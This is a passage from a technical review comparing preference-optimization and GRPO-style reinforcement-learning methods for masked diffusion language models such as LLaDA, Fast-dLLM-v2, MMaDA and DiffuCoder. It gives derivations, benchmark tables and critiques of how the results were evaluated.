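| MATH | 42.48 | 43.64 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| GPQA | 19.19 | 19.19 | 0 | 3.6 |
| HumanEval+ | 34.1 | 39.0 | 4.9 | 3.0 (HumanEval) |
| MBPP+ | 38.1 | 37.0 | −1.1 | 1.8 (MBPP) |
| LiveCodeBench | 6.07 | 6.54 | 0.5 | not tested |
| IFEval | 53.23 | 59.52 | 6.3 | 4.0 |

A one-point gain on GSM8K is about 13 questions, too few to rule out chance. The two evaluations nearly agree on the starting model, at 78.47 and 78.6, so almost all of the discrepancy comes from LLaDA 1.5. A protocol that was harder overall would probably have lowered both models' scores.

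The protocols differ in several ways. Zhu and colleagues included four solved examples in the GSM8K prompt (a four-shot evaluation) and chose the best decoding strategy for each task. Zhang and colleagues gave no examples, always selected the most probable tokens and allowed up to 2,048 tokens per answer. They also sped up generation by reusing intermediate results for earlier text, which is only an approximation in a model like LLaDA. Any of these choices could favour one model over the other, and the published scores do not separate their effects.

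The unchanged GPQA score is weak evidence because both models scored below 25%, the expected score from random guessing on its four-option questions. They probably scored this low because many answers reached no conclusion or stated one in a form the grading program could not read.

The gain in instruction following replicated much better. LLaDA 1.5 gained 6.3 points on IFEval in Meta's evaluation, more than in the original paper. The gain on HumanEval+ was also larger, which is encouraging, but it amounts to eight problems, and the MBPP+ score fell.

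Results on other reasoning tasks suggest modest gains. Ma and colleagues list third-party scores for MATH500, a 500-question subset of MATH, on which LLaDA 1.5 scored 35.8, two questions below LLaDA Instruct's 36.2. On Countdown, a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target, the score rose from 20.7 to 26.2, and on small Sudoku puzzles it rose from 11.7 to 15.2.

A second set of puzzle results, for answer lengths of 128, 256 and 512 tokens, comes from *SPG* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for masked diffusion models, and appears in *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (2026). On Countdown, LLaDA 1.5 scored higher than LLaDA at every length, by 3.1 to 4.7 points, or 8 to 12 of the 256 test questions. On Sudoku, with three solved examples in the prompt, it scored 1.7 points higher at 128 tokens, 0.8 lower at 256 and 2.8 higher at 512. Its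 best Sudoku score was 29.0, while the version of LLaDA trained specifically on these puzzles in *SPG* reached 94.0.

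## Other preference losses, and a comparison on the same data

VRPO is one of several ways to train masked diffusion models on preferences. ELBO-KTO needs only labels on individual answers, energy matching uses numerical rewards, and Meta's dTRPO compares the probabilities of unmasking paths instead of whole answers. Several of these methods are more similar to VRPO than they appear from their derivations.

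### ELBO-KTO: labels instead of pairs

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024 for autoregressive models, can learn from judgements of single answers, such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, rather than comparisons between two. It borrows from prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. In KTO, the outcome is how much training has raised an answer's log-probability, and the reference point is the KL divergence between the model and the reference model. The training objective favours outcomes above this point for good answers and below it for bad ones.

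A diffusion model makes both quantities hard to compute. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* replaces the first with a difference of two ELBO estimates, as in VRPO, and the second with an average over the batch. For a batch of $m$ labelled answers, the loss of the resulting method, ELBO-KTO, is

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lambda_i\Big[1-\sigma\big(\beta\,s_i\,(\hat r_i-\hat b)\big)\Big],\qquad \hat r_i=\hat{\mathcal B}_\theta(y_i)-\hat{\mathcal B}_{\rm ref}(y_i),\qquad \hat b=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\hat r_j$$

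where $s_i$ is $+1$ for a good answer and $-1$ for a bad one, and $\lambda_i$ sets the relative weight of the two classes.

The baseline is the batch average $\hat b$, which uses only numbers that training has already computed. KTO's original KL term would require sampling new answers from the model and estimating their likelihoods. With the baseline, the loss rewards a good answer for gaining more probability than the average answer in its batch, so it still compares answers, but the answers are to unrelated prompts. If training raises all the estimates in a batch by the same amount, the centred scores $\hat r_i-\hat b$ stay the same. In three training settings, adding the baseline improved the win rate over LLaDA by 5.3 to 9.3 percentage points.

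ELBO-KTO, a paper from LinkedIn, trained LLaDA 8B Instruct separately on two datasets. The kto-mix-14k dataset has about 13,500 labelled training answers, and UltraFeedback-Binary has 61,100 training pairs, which were split into separate good and bad examples. GPT-4o mini then compared each new answer with one from the original LLaDA, in both orders, and ties counted as half a win.

| Win rate against LLaDA 8B Instruct (%) | kto-mix-14k | UltraFeedback-Binary |
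|---|---|---|
| ELBO-KTO | 65.9 | 62.3 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 57.2 | 60.3 |
| Good answers from the dataset | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| Bad answers from the dataset | 47.3 | 40.0 |

ELBO-KTO's win rates were similar with a second judge, GPT-4.1 mini, at 63.8% and 62.2%. The model trained on UltraFeedback-Binary also improved from 79.5 to 82.8 on GSM8K, while its scores on four other benchmarks changed by less than a point.

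ELBO-KTO's lead over LLaDA 1.5 does not show that unpaired labels work as well as pairs, because ELBO-KTO trained on data from the same collections as the test prompts, while LLaDA 1.5 trained on pairs from other sources. A fair test would run VRPO on the original UltraFeedback pairs. Both ELBO-KTO datasets also derive from paired comparisons, so the experiments do not show how well the method performs on the uneven feedback that real users give. The researchers simulated one kind of imbalance by removing examples from one class and reweighting the rest. Removing good answers lowered the win rate much more than removing bad ones.

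### Why shared masks matter more for ELBO-KTO

Slides for *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* report how the sampling choices from VRPO affect the win rate on kto-mix-14k:

| Masked copies | Masking levels | Same masks for model and reference | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | yes | 57.0 |
| 4 | 4 | yes | 62.5 |
| 8 | 8 | yes | 65.9 |
| 8 | 4 | yes | 64.6 |
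| 8 | 1 | yes | 66.0 |
| 8 | 8 | no | 61.1 |

More copies helped, as they did for VRPO. The number of levels made little difference, while sharing masks added 4.8 points. In the VRPO ablation, by contrast, a separate level for each copy helped on every benchmark and sharing masks had mixed effects. The 90% confidence interval for the main result extends about two points either way, so chance could explain the differences between numbers of levels but is less likely to explain the effect of sharing masks.

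The shape of the KTO loss may explain the difference. In DPO, noise in the score pushes a pair's gradient weight, $\sigma(-s)$, towards 0 or 1, but near the start of training the weights still average about one half. In KTO, the weight is proportional to $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, where $z$ is the centred score times $\beta$. This expression is largest at $z=0$ and approaches zero on both sides. If noise moves $z$ from 0 to 4 or −4, the expression drops from 0.25 to 0.018, and the answer hardly contributes to training. Noise can therefore remove much of the learning signal in KTO.

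### Stepwise decomposition

*Discrete Diffusion Trajectory Alignment via Stepwise Decomposition* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the whole unmasking path, rather than from the probability of a finished answer as VRPO and ELBO-KTO do. The usual training goal, high reward with little movement away from the reference model, is awkward to apply to a path because averaging over complete paths takes a lot of compute, and reward functions score finished answers, not the partly masked texts along the way.

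Stepwise decomposition preference optimization (SDPO) divides preference training into a smaller problem for each partly masked text. It treats the masked tokens as independent, so the network's predictions for them define a probability for every possible completion. SDPO trains this distribution towards completions with a high reward and penalises movement away from the reference model's distribution. Computing a completion's probability takes a single forward pass, and the reward function can score the completion because it is a full answer.

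Han and colleagues prove that solving all of these smaller problems also solves the problem for the whole path, but with a different reward. The new reward is a sum over steps, and the term for a step is larger if the tokens revealed at that step fit high-reward completions. The theorem therefore does not prove that SDPO optimizes the original reward, although the two rewards had a correlation of 0.78 on 150 sampled paths from a DNA-design model.

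The general loss compares any number of scored answers to the same prompt. For a preference pair it reduces to

$$-\,\mathbb E\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d_t(y_w)-d_t(y_l)\,]\big)\Big],\qquad d_t(y)=\frac1t\sum_{i\in M}\log\frac{p_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_t)}{p_{\rm ref}(y_i\mid x,y_t)}$$

with the weight that Han and colleagues chose. Here $d_t(y)$ is a one-draw estimate of the difference between the two models' ELBOs. For pairs, SDPO is therefore almost the same as VRPO with one masked copy and shared masks, except that the better and worse answers also share a masking level. The two groups interpret the randomness differently. Zhu and colleagues treat it as an error and average several draws before applying $\log\sigma$. Han and colleagues apply $\log\sigma$ to each draw and treat the average of the resulting losses as the objective.

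They fine-tuned LLaDA 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback and compared the result with several baselines, including D2-DPO (Borso et al., 2025), which derives a DPO loss for diffusion models that change tokens in continuous time. This loss compares transition rates between texts instead of the probabilities of answers.

| Benchmark | LLaDA Instruct | D2-DPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.6 | 78.1 | 81.2 |
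| IFEval | 52.9 | 53.8 | 55.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate against GPT-4, adjusted for length) | 10.6 | 12.1 | 14.2 |

This comparison omits VRPO, but the group's experiments on biological sequences include it. In a protein-design task, SDPO raised a predicted stability score from −0.54 to 1.40, compared with 0.55 for VRPO and 0.50 for D2-DPO. In an ablation with only two samples per protein structure and no new samples during training, SDPO scored 0.53, about the same as VRPO. With 25 samples, it scored 1.12. SDPO's lead therefore seems to come mainly from comparing many scored samples at once, not from dividing the path into steps. An ordinary preference dataset has only two answers per prompt, so it would not provide this benefit.

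### Energy matching

DPO uses only the information that one answer is better than another. Shankar (2026), in *Energy Matching based Preference Learning for Diffusion Language Models*, uses the size of the difference as well. With $h_\theta(y)$ again standing for the change in an answer's log-probability relative to the reference model, the pairwise loss is

$$\Big(h_\theta(y)-h_\theta(y')-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big]\Big)^2$$

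This loss is zero when the change in log-probability matches the difference in reward, as it does at the optimum of the objective behind DPO.

As in VRPO, a difference of ELBOs does not bound the true difference, so reducing the estimated loss may not reduce the true loss. Shankar adds an upper bound on each likelihood. Together, the upper and lower bounds give an interval that contains the expression inside the square. Training minimises the larger of the squares at the interval's two ends, which is never smaller than the true loss.

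The experiments only weakly support this approach. Shankar trained LLaDA on a fixed set of scored answers that another model produced during its own training. The version with both bounds scored 68.5 on GSM8K, against 58.2 for DPO with ELBOs. But Shankar lists the original LLaDA at 68.7 to 78.2, depending on the length of the answers, so neither loss clearly improved on the starting model, at least on this benchmark. The VRPO score in the same comparison, 63.9, comes from different preference data.

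### dTRPO: a preference loss for paths

Trajectory reduction policy optimization (dTRPO), which Zhang and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026, applies the DPO loss directly to unmasking paths. It treats generation as a decision process. The state is the current partly masked text and the number of steps left, and an action fills in some of the masks. Every path $\tau$ starts from the fully masked text $\tau_0$ and ends with the finished answer $\tau_T$. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of the steps:

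$$\pi_\theta(\tau)=\prod_{k=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(\tau_k\mid\tau_{k-1})$$

Unlike the likelihood of an answer, the probability of a single path involves no sum over other paths. DPO's derivation also works for paths, which gives the loss

$$-\,\mathbb E\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^w)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(\tau^w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^l)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(\tau^l)}\right)\right]$$

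where $\tau^w$ and $\tau^l$ are paths to the better and the worse answer.

Preference datasets, though, record answers without unmasking paths, and an answer from a person or an autoregressive model never had one. dTRPO therefore constructs a path by masking parts of the finished answer again. A path of $T$ steps would also need $T$ forward passes under each model, and most of dTRPO's theory is about how to avoid that computation.

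### Why only newly unmasked tokens count

Consider a step that lowers the masking level from $t$ to $s$. There are three possibilities for each position:

- A token that is already visible stays the same, with probability 1.
- A masked position stays masked, with probability $s/t$.
- A masked position becomes the token $y_i$, with probability $(1-s/t)\,p_\theta(y_i\mid x,\tau_{k-1})$.

If the step fills the positions in a set $I$, containing $n$ positions, and leaves $u$ positions masked, its probability is

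$$\pi_\theta(\tau_k\mid\tau_{k-1})=\Big(\frac st\Big)^{u}\Big(1-\frac st\Big)^{n}\prod_{i\in I}p_\theta(y_i\mid x,\tau_{k-1})$$

The factors with $s$ and $t$ come from the masking schedule, not from the network. They can be extreme. For a step that fills 3 of 32 masked positions, they multiply to about 0.00005. Zhang and colleagues warn that such factors can swamp the network's own probabilities and make training unstable. But the reference model has exactly the same factors for the same step, so they cancel in the ratio:

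$$\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau_k\mid\tau_{k-1})}{\pi_{\rm ref}(\tau_k\mid\tau_{k-1})}=\prod_{i\in I}\frac{p_\theta(y_i\mid x,\tau_{k-1})}{p_{\rm ref}(y_i\mid x,\tau_{k-1})}$$

Only the newly filled positions remain, because visible tokens contribute a factor of 1 under both models and positions that stay masked contribute only the schedule factor.

In the two-token example from the VRPO section, one path fills in A and then B. Both models give A a probability of 0.5, so the ratio for the first step is 1. The model in training then gives B a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.8, so the ratio for the second step is 1.125. The log-ratio for the whole path is 0 + 0.118 = 0.118.

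The cancellation assumes that the positions to fill are chosen at random. dTRPO instead fills the positions where the network is most confident, because people usually decode this way. The choice then depends on the network, and the reference model might have filled different positions, so the schedule factors no longer describe the step exactly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this violates an independence assumption in their derivation. When they tried random selection instead, the results on MATH, HumanEval+ and IFEval changed little.

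### One forward pass per answer

To avoid running the network at every step, dTRPO samples one step from each block and multiplies its log-ratio by the number of steps in the block, $T_B$. In the two-token example, this gives $2\times0=0$ or $2\times0.118=0.236$, each half the time, and the average is the correct value of 0.118. The variance of the estimate is $\sum_b T_B^2\,\sigma_b^2$, where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the log-ratio among the steps in block $b$. Zhang and colleagues consider this variance acceptable because blocks are short, typically at most 32 tokens. They prove that the estimate is correct on average for a given path, but its noise still biases the loss, as it does in VRPO.

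Even with one step per block, an answer with ten blocks would seem to need ten passes, because the network needs a different input for each block. The predictions for block 7 require complete text in blocks 1 to 6 and a partly masked block 7. dTRPO solves this with block attention, which places two copies of the answer in one input:

1. In one copy, every block is partly masked, each at its own sampled step.
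2. The other copy contains the complete answer.
3. An attention mask restricts each position in the masked copy to its own block in that copy and the earlier blocks in the complete copy.

A single pass then gives the same predictions as ten separate passes. The input is about twice as long as the answer, so the pass takes more compute than an ordinary one, but the number of passes no longer grows with the number of blocks. A preference pair needs four passes, as in ordinary DPO, compared with 32 for VRPO with eight masked copies.

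Block attention suits block diffusion models because their blocks never depend on later text. LLaDA treats the whole answer as one block, so a single pass covers one step of that answer. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report improvements over LLaDA on MATH, HumanEval+ and IFEval.

Other losses for block diffusion can work with a single draw. Bie and colleagues used a one-draw ELBO estimate to train LLaDA2.0 with DPO on 1.5 million pairs.

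### Four objectives on the same data

Differences in data and starting models make most published comparisons of preference losses hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by training one model, Fast-dLLM-v2-7B, with four objectives on the same 500,000 preference pairs. Fast-dLLM-v2-7B is a block diffusion model with 32-token blocks, converted from the autoregressive model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The pairs, all from public datasets, cover general instructions, math and code. Each run used the same training configuration, lasted one epoch, and updated only the MLP and output layers. The dTRPO run took about five hours on 64 A100 GPUs.

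The objectives differ in how they use the predictions for the masked tokens:

- ELBO fine-tuning raises the likelihood bound of the training answers and makes no comparison between better and worse ones.
- VRPO adds up the log-probabilities of all masked tokens with the ELBO weights and uses the result in the DPO loss.
- DPO with a block-wise one-pass estimate averages the log-probabilities of the masked tokens without those weights. The estimate comes from earlier work on reinforcement learning.
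- dTRPO uses only the newly filled tokens, about three per block.

All four use the same kind of forward pass, so VRPO had only one masked copy of each answer here, not the eight that Zhu and colleagues recommend. Each block in that copy did have its own masking level. The comparison holds computation equal but does not test VRPO at its best.

| Benchmark | Fast-dLLM-v2 | ELBO fine-tuning | VRPO | DPO, one-pass | dTRPO |
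|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 20.7 | 12.6 | 24.2 | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| GSM8K | 82.3 | 80.0 | 83.2 | 85.4 | 86.0 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 58.5 | 63.3 | 63.2 | 64.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 11.6 | 11.6 | 12.9 | 11.0 | 15.2 |
| MBPP+ | 51.6 | 52.4 | 50.5 | 46.3 | 51.6 |
| HumanEval+ | 59.1 | 59.1 | 57.3 | 51.8 | 63.4 |
| IFEval | 62.1 | 51.0 | 65.1 | 65.6 | 65.1 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 7.3 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
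| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 3.2 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The choice among the three preference losses hardly mattered for instruction following. Their IFEval scores differ by only three of the 541 prompts, and their MT-Bench scores are nearly equal. All three also improved on the starting model in math.

The differences are larger on code and GPQA. DPO with the one-pass estimate lowered HumanEval+ by 7.3 points and MBPP+ by 5.3, while dTRPO raised HumanEval+ by 4.3 and left MBPP+ unchanged. Compared with VRPO, dTRPO solved 10 more of the 164 HumanEval+ problems and answered 12 more of the 198 GPQA questions correctly. Either difference alone could be due to chance, but dTRPO matched or beat VRPO on all nine benchmarks, which is stronger evidence.

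Zhang and colleagues report their largest gain, 9.6 points, on GPQA. The starting model scored below chance on that benchmark, as did LLaDA in the same evaluation, so better-formatted answers could account for part of the improvement.

Preference training also recovered only part of what the model lost in its conversion from Qwen2.5. On MATH, the conversion lowered the score from 73.1 to 60.3, and dTRPO raised it to 64.3. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still scored higher than every diffusion model in the comparison on all nine benchmarks.

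### Where dTRPO's lead might come from

dTRPO's theory does not readily explain its lead over VRPO. Suppose that $l$ of the 32 tokens in a block are masked and that dTRPO picks three of them at random. Multiplying their log-ratios by the number of steps, about 32/3, gives on average $32/l$ times the sum over all the masked tokens. The ELBO with a fixed number of masked tokens uses the same weight. With random selection, dTRPO would therefore estimate essentially the same quantity as VRPO, but from fewer tokens and with more noise.

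Selecting tokens by confidence changes the quantity, but random selection performed about as well in the ablation. Taking two sampled steps per block instead of one also made little difference, but filling more tokens per step lowered performance. Filling every masked position in one step resembles the one-pass estimate, which did worst on code.

The shared configuration may also have favoured some objectives. The one-pass version averages log-probabilities while the others sum them, so its scores are much smaller and the same $\beta$ has a different effect. Zhang and colleagues found dTRPO stable over a wide range of $\beta$ but do not report a similar search for the other losses.

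### What the fine-tuning baseline learned from

ELBO fine-tuning lowered IFEval from 62.1 to 51.0, while all three preference losses raised it. How strongly this supports learning from comparisons over imitating answers depends on which answers the ELBO baseline imitated. Zhang and colleagues state that the baseline used the same training data as dTRPO and computed the ELBO loss on masked tokens, but they do not specify whether those data included only the better answer in each pair or both. Fine-tuning on preference data normally uses only the better answers. If this run used both, it also trained the model to produce the worse ones.

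Its other scores suggest a more specific failure than weaker instruction following. MT-Bench grades run from 1 to 10, so an average of 1.01 means that nearly every answer received the lowest grade. Yet the same model solved 80% of GSM8K problems and did as well as the starting model on code, so it had not lost its general ability. A problem with how it formatted or ended open-ended answers would fit the scores better, but the published results do not establish the cause. This fine-tuning run went badly, but it does not show that fine-tuning on good answers must harm a diffusion model.

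### Other loss functions and the limits of the comparison

Zhang and colleagues kept dTRPO's estimate and replaced the DPO loss with three alternatives from work on autoregressive models. IPO uses the squared distance between the score and a fixed target, so it stops rewarding a wider gap once the score reaches that target. The RSO version uses a hinge loss, which gives no incentive to widen the gap beyond a certain margin. APO controls whether each answer's probability rises or falls, as well as the gap between them. The best loss varied across MATH, HumanEval+ and IFEval, and DPO did best on instruction following. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their estimate is robust to the choice of loss. So these losses could be applied to a diffusion model without a new derivation, once a suitable log-ratio was available.

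The main comparison covers one base model, and Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. The ranking of preference losses may not hold for a model like LLaDA, which was trained from scratch and without a block structure.

Fast-dLLM-v2's baseline score on Arena-Hard is also uncertain. The main results list it as 1.26, but a separate comparison of generation speed lists it as 6.79. dTRPO's score of 7.41 is a gain of 6.2 points over the lower figure but only 0.6 over the higher one. The lower figure seems more likely to be correct, because it also appears on Zhang and colleagues' project page and fits the starting model's poor MT-Bench result. The 6.79 may be a copying error, since it is also Dream's Arena-Hard score in the main results.

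## GRPO with token-level estimates: d1, MMaDA and DiffuCoder

Training with a preference loss uses a fixed set of answers. In GRPO, the model writes new answers throughout training, which requires computation for generation as well as for estimating likelihoods. GRPO also needs finer estimates than DPO, because it compares each token's probability under the current model with its probability under the older copy that wrote the answer. Both probabilities are conditioned on the text to the token's left, but a diffusion model may choose a token before filling in that text.

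Three methods from 2025 keep GRPO's formula but put a masked copy of the answer in place of the text to the left:

$$\hat\rho_{i,k}=\frac{p_\theta(o_{i,k}\mid x',\,\tilde o_i)}{p_{\rm old}(o_{i,k}\mid x',\,\tilde o_i)}$$

Here $\tilde o_i$ is answer $i$ with some or all of its tokens masked, and $x'$ is the prompt, which may also contain masks. The methods differ mainly in what they mask:

| Method | Prompt | Answer | Passes per model in each update | Tokens that get a score |
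|---|---|---|---|---|
| diffu-GRPO | 15% masked at random | fully masked | 1 | all, with none of the answer visible |
| UniGRPO | intact | a varying share masked | 1 | only the masked ones |
| coupled-GRPO | intact | fully masked, then under two complementary masks | 3 | all, once with none of the answer visible and once with part of it |

Other methods use a single ratio for the whole answer, which the next section covers.

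### diffu-GRPO: one pass over a fully masked answer

Zhao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *d1*, presented diffu-GRPO as the first policy-gradient method for masked diffusion language models. It works as follows:

1. The old copy of the model writes a group of answers to a prompt by ordinary step-by-step decoding. The rewards give each answer its advantage, here the distance from the group's average without division by the standard deviation.
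2. The algorithm masks the whole answer and hides each prompt token with a probability of 15%.
3. The current, old and reference models each run once on this input, which gives a probability for every token of the answer.
4. The algorithm updates the weights, draws a new prompt mask and repeats steps 2 and 3. After a set number of updates, it returns to step 1 for new answers.

Zhao and colleagues estimate the probability of a whole answer in one pass, as the product of these token probabilities. They rejected LLaDA's estimator, which averages over 128 masked copies, because backpropagating through so many passes would take too much time and memory.

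Generating an answer still takes many more forward passes than scoring it. Zhao and colleagues fill in two tokens per step, so a 256-token answer takes 128 passes. Scoring it for 12 updates takes 36, 12 for each of the three models. Reusing each batch of answers for many updates therefore saves compute, but too much reuse can make the model overfit to the batch. The random prompt masks reduce this risk by giving each update a slightly different input. With them, training on GSM8K remained stable at 12 and even 24 updates per batch, while Zhao and colleagues put the usual limit at about two. Masking 10% or 30% of the prompt worked slightly better than masking none of it, but at 70% the reward dropped sharply after 3,000 steps.

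### Results of d1

Zhao and colleagues trained LLaDA 8B Instruct separately for each task, on eight A100 GPUs. They used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of the full weights. The complete d1 recipe first fine-tunes the model on s1K, a set of 1,000 questions with detailed worked solutions, and then applies diffu-GRPO. These are the scores for answers of 256 tokens, the length used in reinforcement learning:

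| | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B Instruct | 76.7 | 32.4 | 19.5 | 6.7 |
| Fine-tuning only | 78.8 | 32.6 | 14.5 | 8.5 |
| diffu-GRPO only | 79.8 | 37.2 | 31.3 | 12.9 |
| Both (d1) | 81.1 | 38.6 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

Zhao and colleagues also tested answers of 128 and 512 tokens. diffu-GRPO alone beat both the original model and the fine-tuned one in all 12 combinations of task and length. The full recipe gained most on Countdown at 512 tokens, where the score rose from 16.0 to 42.2.

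The evaluation favoured the models trained with reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues tested them every 100 steps from step 600 onwards and reported the best result, but they tested the fine-tuned model only at its final checkpoint. Training on GSM8K lasted 7,700 steps, so the reported score is the best of about 70. Choosing the best checkpoint could explain part of the 3.1 to 6.2 point math gains in the table, but hardly the 26-point gain on Countdown.

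Two further claims in the paper are stronger than its results. Zhao and colleagues write that a single model trained on all four tasks loses no accuracy compared with the separate models. But without the fine-tuning stage, the combined model scored 19.5 on Countdown at 256 tokens, the same as before training, while the separate model scored 31.3. They also describe the gains on code as consistent. MBPP scores improved at every length, by 0.4 to 5.8 points depending on the length and the starting model, but HumanEval fell from 37.8 to 34.8 at 512 tokens when training started from LLaDA Instruct.

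### What the one-pass estimate misses

The two-token answer "A B" shows the blind spot of this estimate. Suppose both the current model and its old copy give each token a probability of 0.5 when both positions are masked. Once one token is visible, the models differ:

| | Current model | Old copy |
|---|---|---|
| B, once A is visible | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A, once B is visible | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Likelihood under random-order decoding | 0.425 | 0.375 |
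| One-pass estimate | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The current model is 1.13 times as likely as the old copy to write this answer, but the one-pass ratio is 1. If the old copy is also the reference model, the estimated KL term is 0. In general, a change that affects only the predictions made from a partly visible answer changes neither the ratio nor the KL estimate. Clipping and the KL penalty, which are meant to keep the model from moving too far, therefore don't directly limit such a change.

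Despite this error, diffu-GRPO trained better models, partly because the rewards do not depend on the estimate. The model generates its answers by normal decoding, so the advantages correctly indicate which ones to reinforce.

The direction of the updates also matters more than the ratio's value. At the first update after generation, the current model and its old copy are identical, so the ratio is 1 under any estimator that gives both models the same masks. The gradient then raises the one-pass probabilities of tokens in good answers. In the example, raising both probabilities from 0.5 to 0.6 would raise the true likelihood from 0.425 to 0.51, because every unmasking path begins with a fully masked answer.

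In a 256-token answer, however, only the first two tokens are predicted with the answer fully masked. The other 254 are predicted with the answer partly revealed, and diffu-GRPO never uses such inputs in its updates. Training can improve these predictions only indirectly, through the shared weights, and improvement is not guaranteed. Randomly masking the prompt does not help, since it hides more of the input instead of revealing part of the answer.

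This mismatch may hurt performance on code most. In Meta's comparison of DPO losses, the one-pass estimate lowered scores on both code benchmarks but raised math scores, and a similar estimate lowered HumanEval scores in the DiffuCoder experiments described below.

### UniGRPO: varying the share of masked tokens

*MMaDA* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) is a diffusion model that handles both text and images, trained starting from the weights of LLaDA 8B Instruct. Its reinforcement-learning method, UniGRPO, leaves the prompt unmasked and masks a different share of the answer at each update. Over several updates, the model therefore trains on answers ranging from almost fully masked to almost complete, as it did in pre-training.

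The estimate still takes one pass per model, but tokens that remain visible contribute nothing to that update. If a draw hides only B in the example, B's ratio is $0.9/0.8=1.125$ and A has no ratio. If it hides both tokens, the result is the same as in diffu-GRPO.

UniGRPO draws a starting masking level and spaces the others evenly, instead of drawing each level independently. In Yang and colleagues' example, on a scale of 1,000 levels, a start at 100 is followed by 300, 500, 700 and 900. The formula in their pseudocode would instead give 325, 550, 775 and 1,000, so the last update would use a fully masked answer. In a test on GSM8K, the reward fluctuated less and rose faster with even spacing than with independent draws.

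Anyone implementing the method from the paper should also check the printed formula for the ratio, which divides one expected log-probability by another. For token B, this gives $\ln 0.9/\ln 0.8=0.47$, which is below 1 even though the token has become more likely. The formula presumably omits the step that turns log-probabilities back into probabilities.

Yang and colleagues compared UniGRPO with d1's masking on GSM8K, starting both runs from the same MMaDA checkpoint. Rewards were higher with UniGRPO throughout training. But UniGRPO leaves the prompt unmasked and also reveals part of the answer, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two changes. It also measured training reward, not accuracy on new questions.

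The full training run used 64 A100 GPUs and ended with 50,000 steps of UniGRPO. Yang and colleagues measured the model after each stage, including on GeoQA, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, and CLEVR, which has questions about images of simple objects:

| | GSM8K | MATH500 | GeoQA | CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After pre-training on text and images | 17.4 | 4.2 | 8.3 | 10.3 |
| After fine-tuning on long worked solutions | 65.2 | 26.5 | 15.9 | 27.5 |
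| After UniGRPO | 73.4 | 36.0 | 21.0 | 34.5 |

UniGRPO's gain of 8.2 points on GSM8K is larger than diffu-GRPO's, but it started from a much weaker model. Yang and colleagues report that MMaDA outperforms LLaDA in math, comparing it with the LLaDA base model's GSM8K score of 70.7. MMaDA started from the weights of LLaDA 8B Instruct, which scored 78.6 in its developers' evaluation. The protocols may differ, but UniGRPO seems to have recovered part of the math ability that the model lost when it learned to handle images.

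### Coupled-GRPO: two complementary masks

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DiffuCoder*, looked for an estimate that scores every token, as diffu-GRPO does, but also shows the network part of the answer. Their method, coupled-GRPO, draws two complementary masks. In an eight-token answer, the first might hide tokens 1, 4 and 5, and the second would then hide tokens 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8. Each token is therefore hidden in exactly one of the two passes, where the network predicts it from the visible ones. A third pass masks the whole answer. Leaving aside the ELBO's weights, the estimate for a token is the average of its two scores:

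$$\log\hat p_\theta(o_k)=\tfrac12\Big[\log p_\theta(o_k\mid x,\ \text{all masked})+\log p_\theta(o_k\mid x,\ \text{partly masked})\Big]$$

The method applies two complementary masks to the same answer. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of AI for programming, describes complementary masks on "paired completions", which suggests two different answers.

For "A B", suppose one mask hides A and the other hides B. The ratio of the current model's probability to its old copy's is then 1.07 for A and 1.06 for B. Their product is 1.13, which matches the ratio of the true likelihoods. With only two tokens, this estimate happens to equal the ELBO. In longer answers the two generally differ, partly because a token is more likely to be hidden by the mask that hides more tokens.

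Two independent masks would take the same computation but cover the tokens unevenly. If each hid half the answer, about a quarter of the tokens would be visible in both passes and receive no score with partial context, while another quarter would receive two. Gong and colleagues prove that complementary masks reduce variance and describe them as a form of antithetic sampling. The term fits better here than in VRPO, because a token hidden by one mask is always visible under the other.

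### Training and results of DiffuCoder

DiffuCoder is a 7-billion-parameter model from Apple and the University of Hong Kong, adapted from the autoregressive Qwen2.5-Coder with 130 billion tokens of further training. For reinforcement learning, Gong and colleagues selected 21,000 hard programming problems with test cases. They ran their experiments on 8 to 10 machines with eight H100 GPUs each.

DiffuCoder samples its training answers at a high temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely choices more common. GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every answer earns the same reward, so the answers need to vary. In a diffusion model, a higher temperature varies both the tokens and the order in which the model fills them in. DiffuCoder was more likely to solve a problem at least once in ten attempts at 1.2 than at 1.0, and training at 1.2 also worked better.

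To test the estimator, Gong and colleagues trained one version with only a fully masked answer and another with independent masks. They first tried d1's prompt masking, but the reward did not rise steadily, so they left the prompt intact in the fully masked version. The last column shows results on BigCodeBench, a benchmark of programming tasks that use common software libraries.

| | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench (completion) |
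|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuCoder-Instruct | 72.0 | 65.2 | 75.1 | 61.9 | 35.7 |
| Coupled-GRPO | 73.2 | 68.3 | 78.6 | 67.5 | 40.4 |
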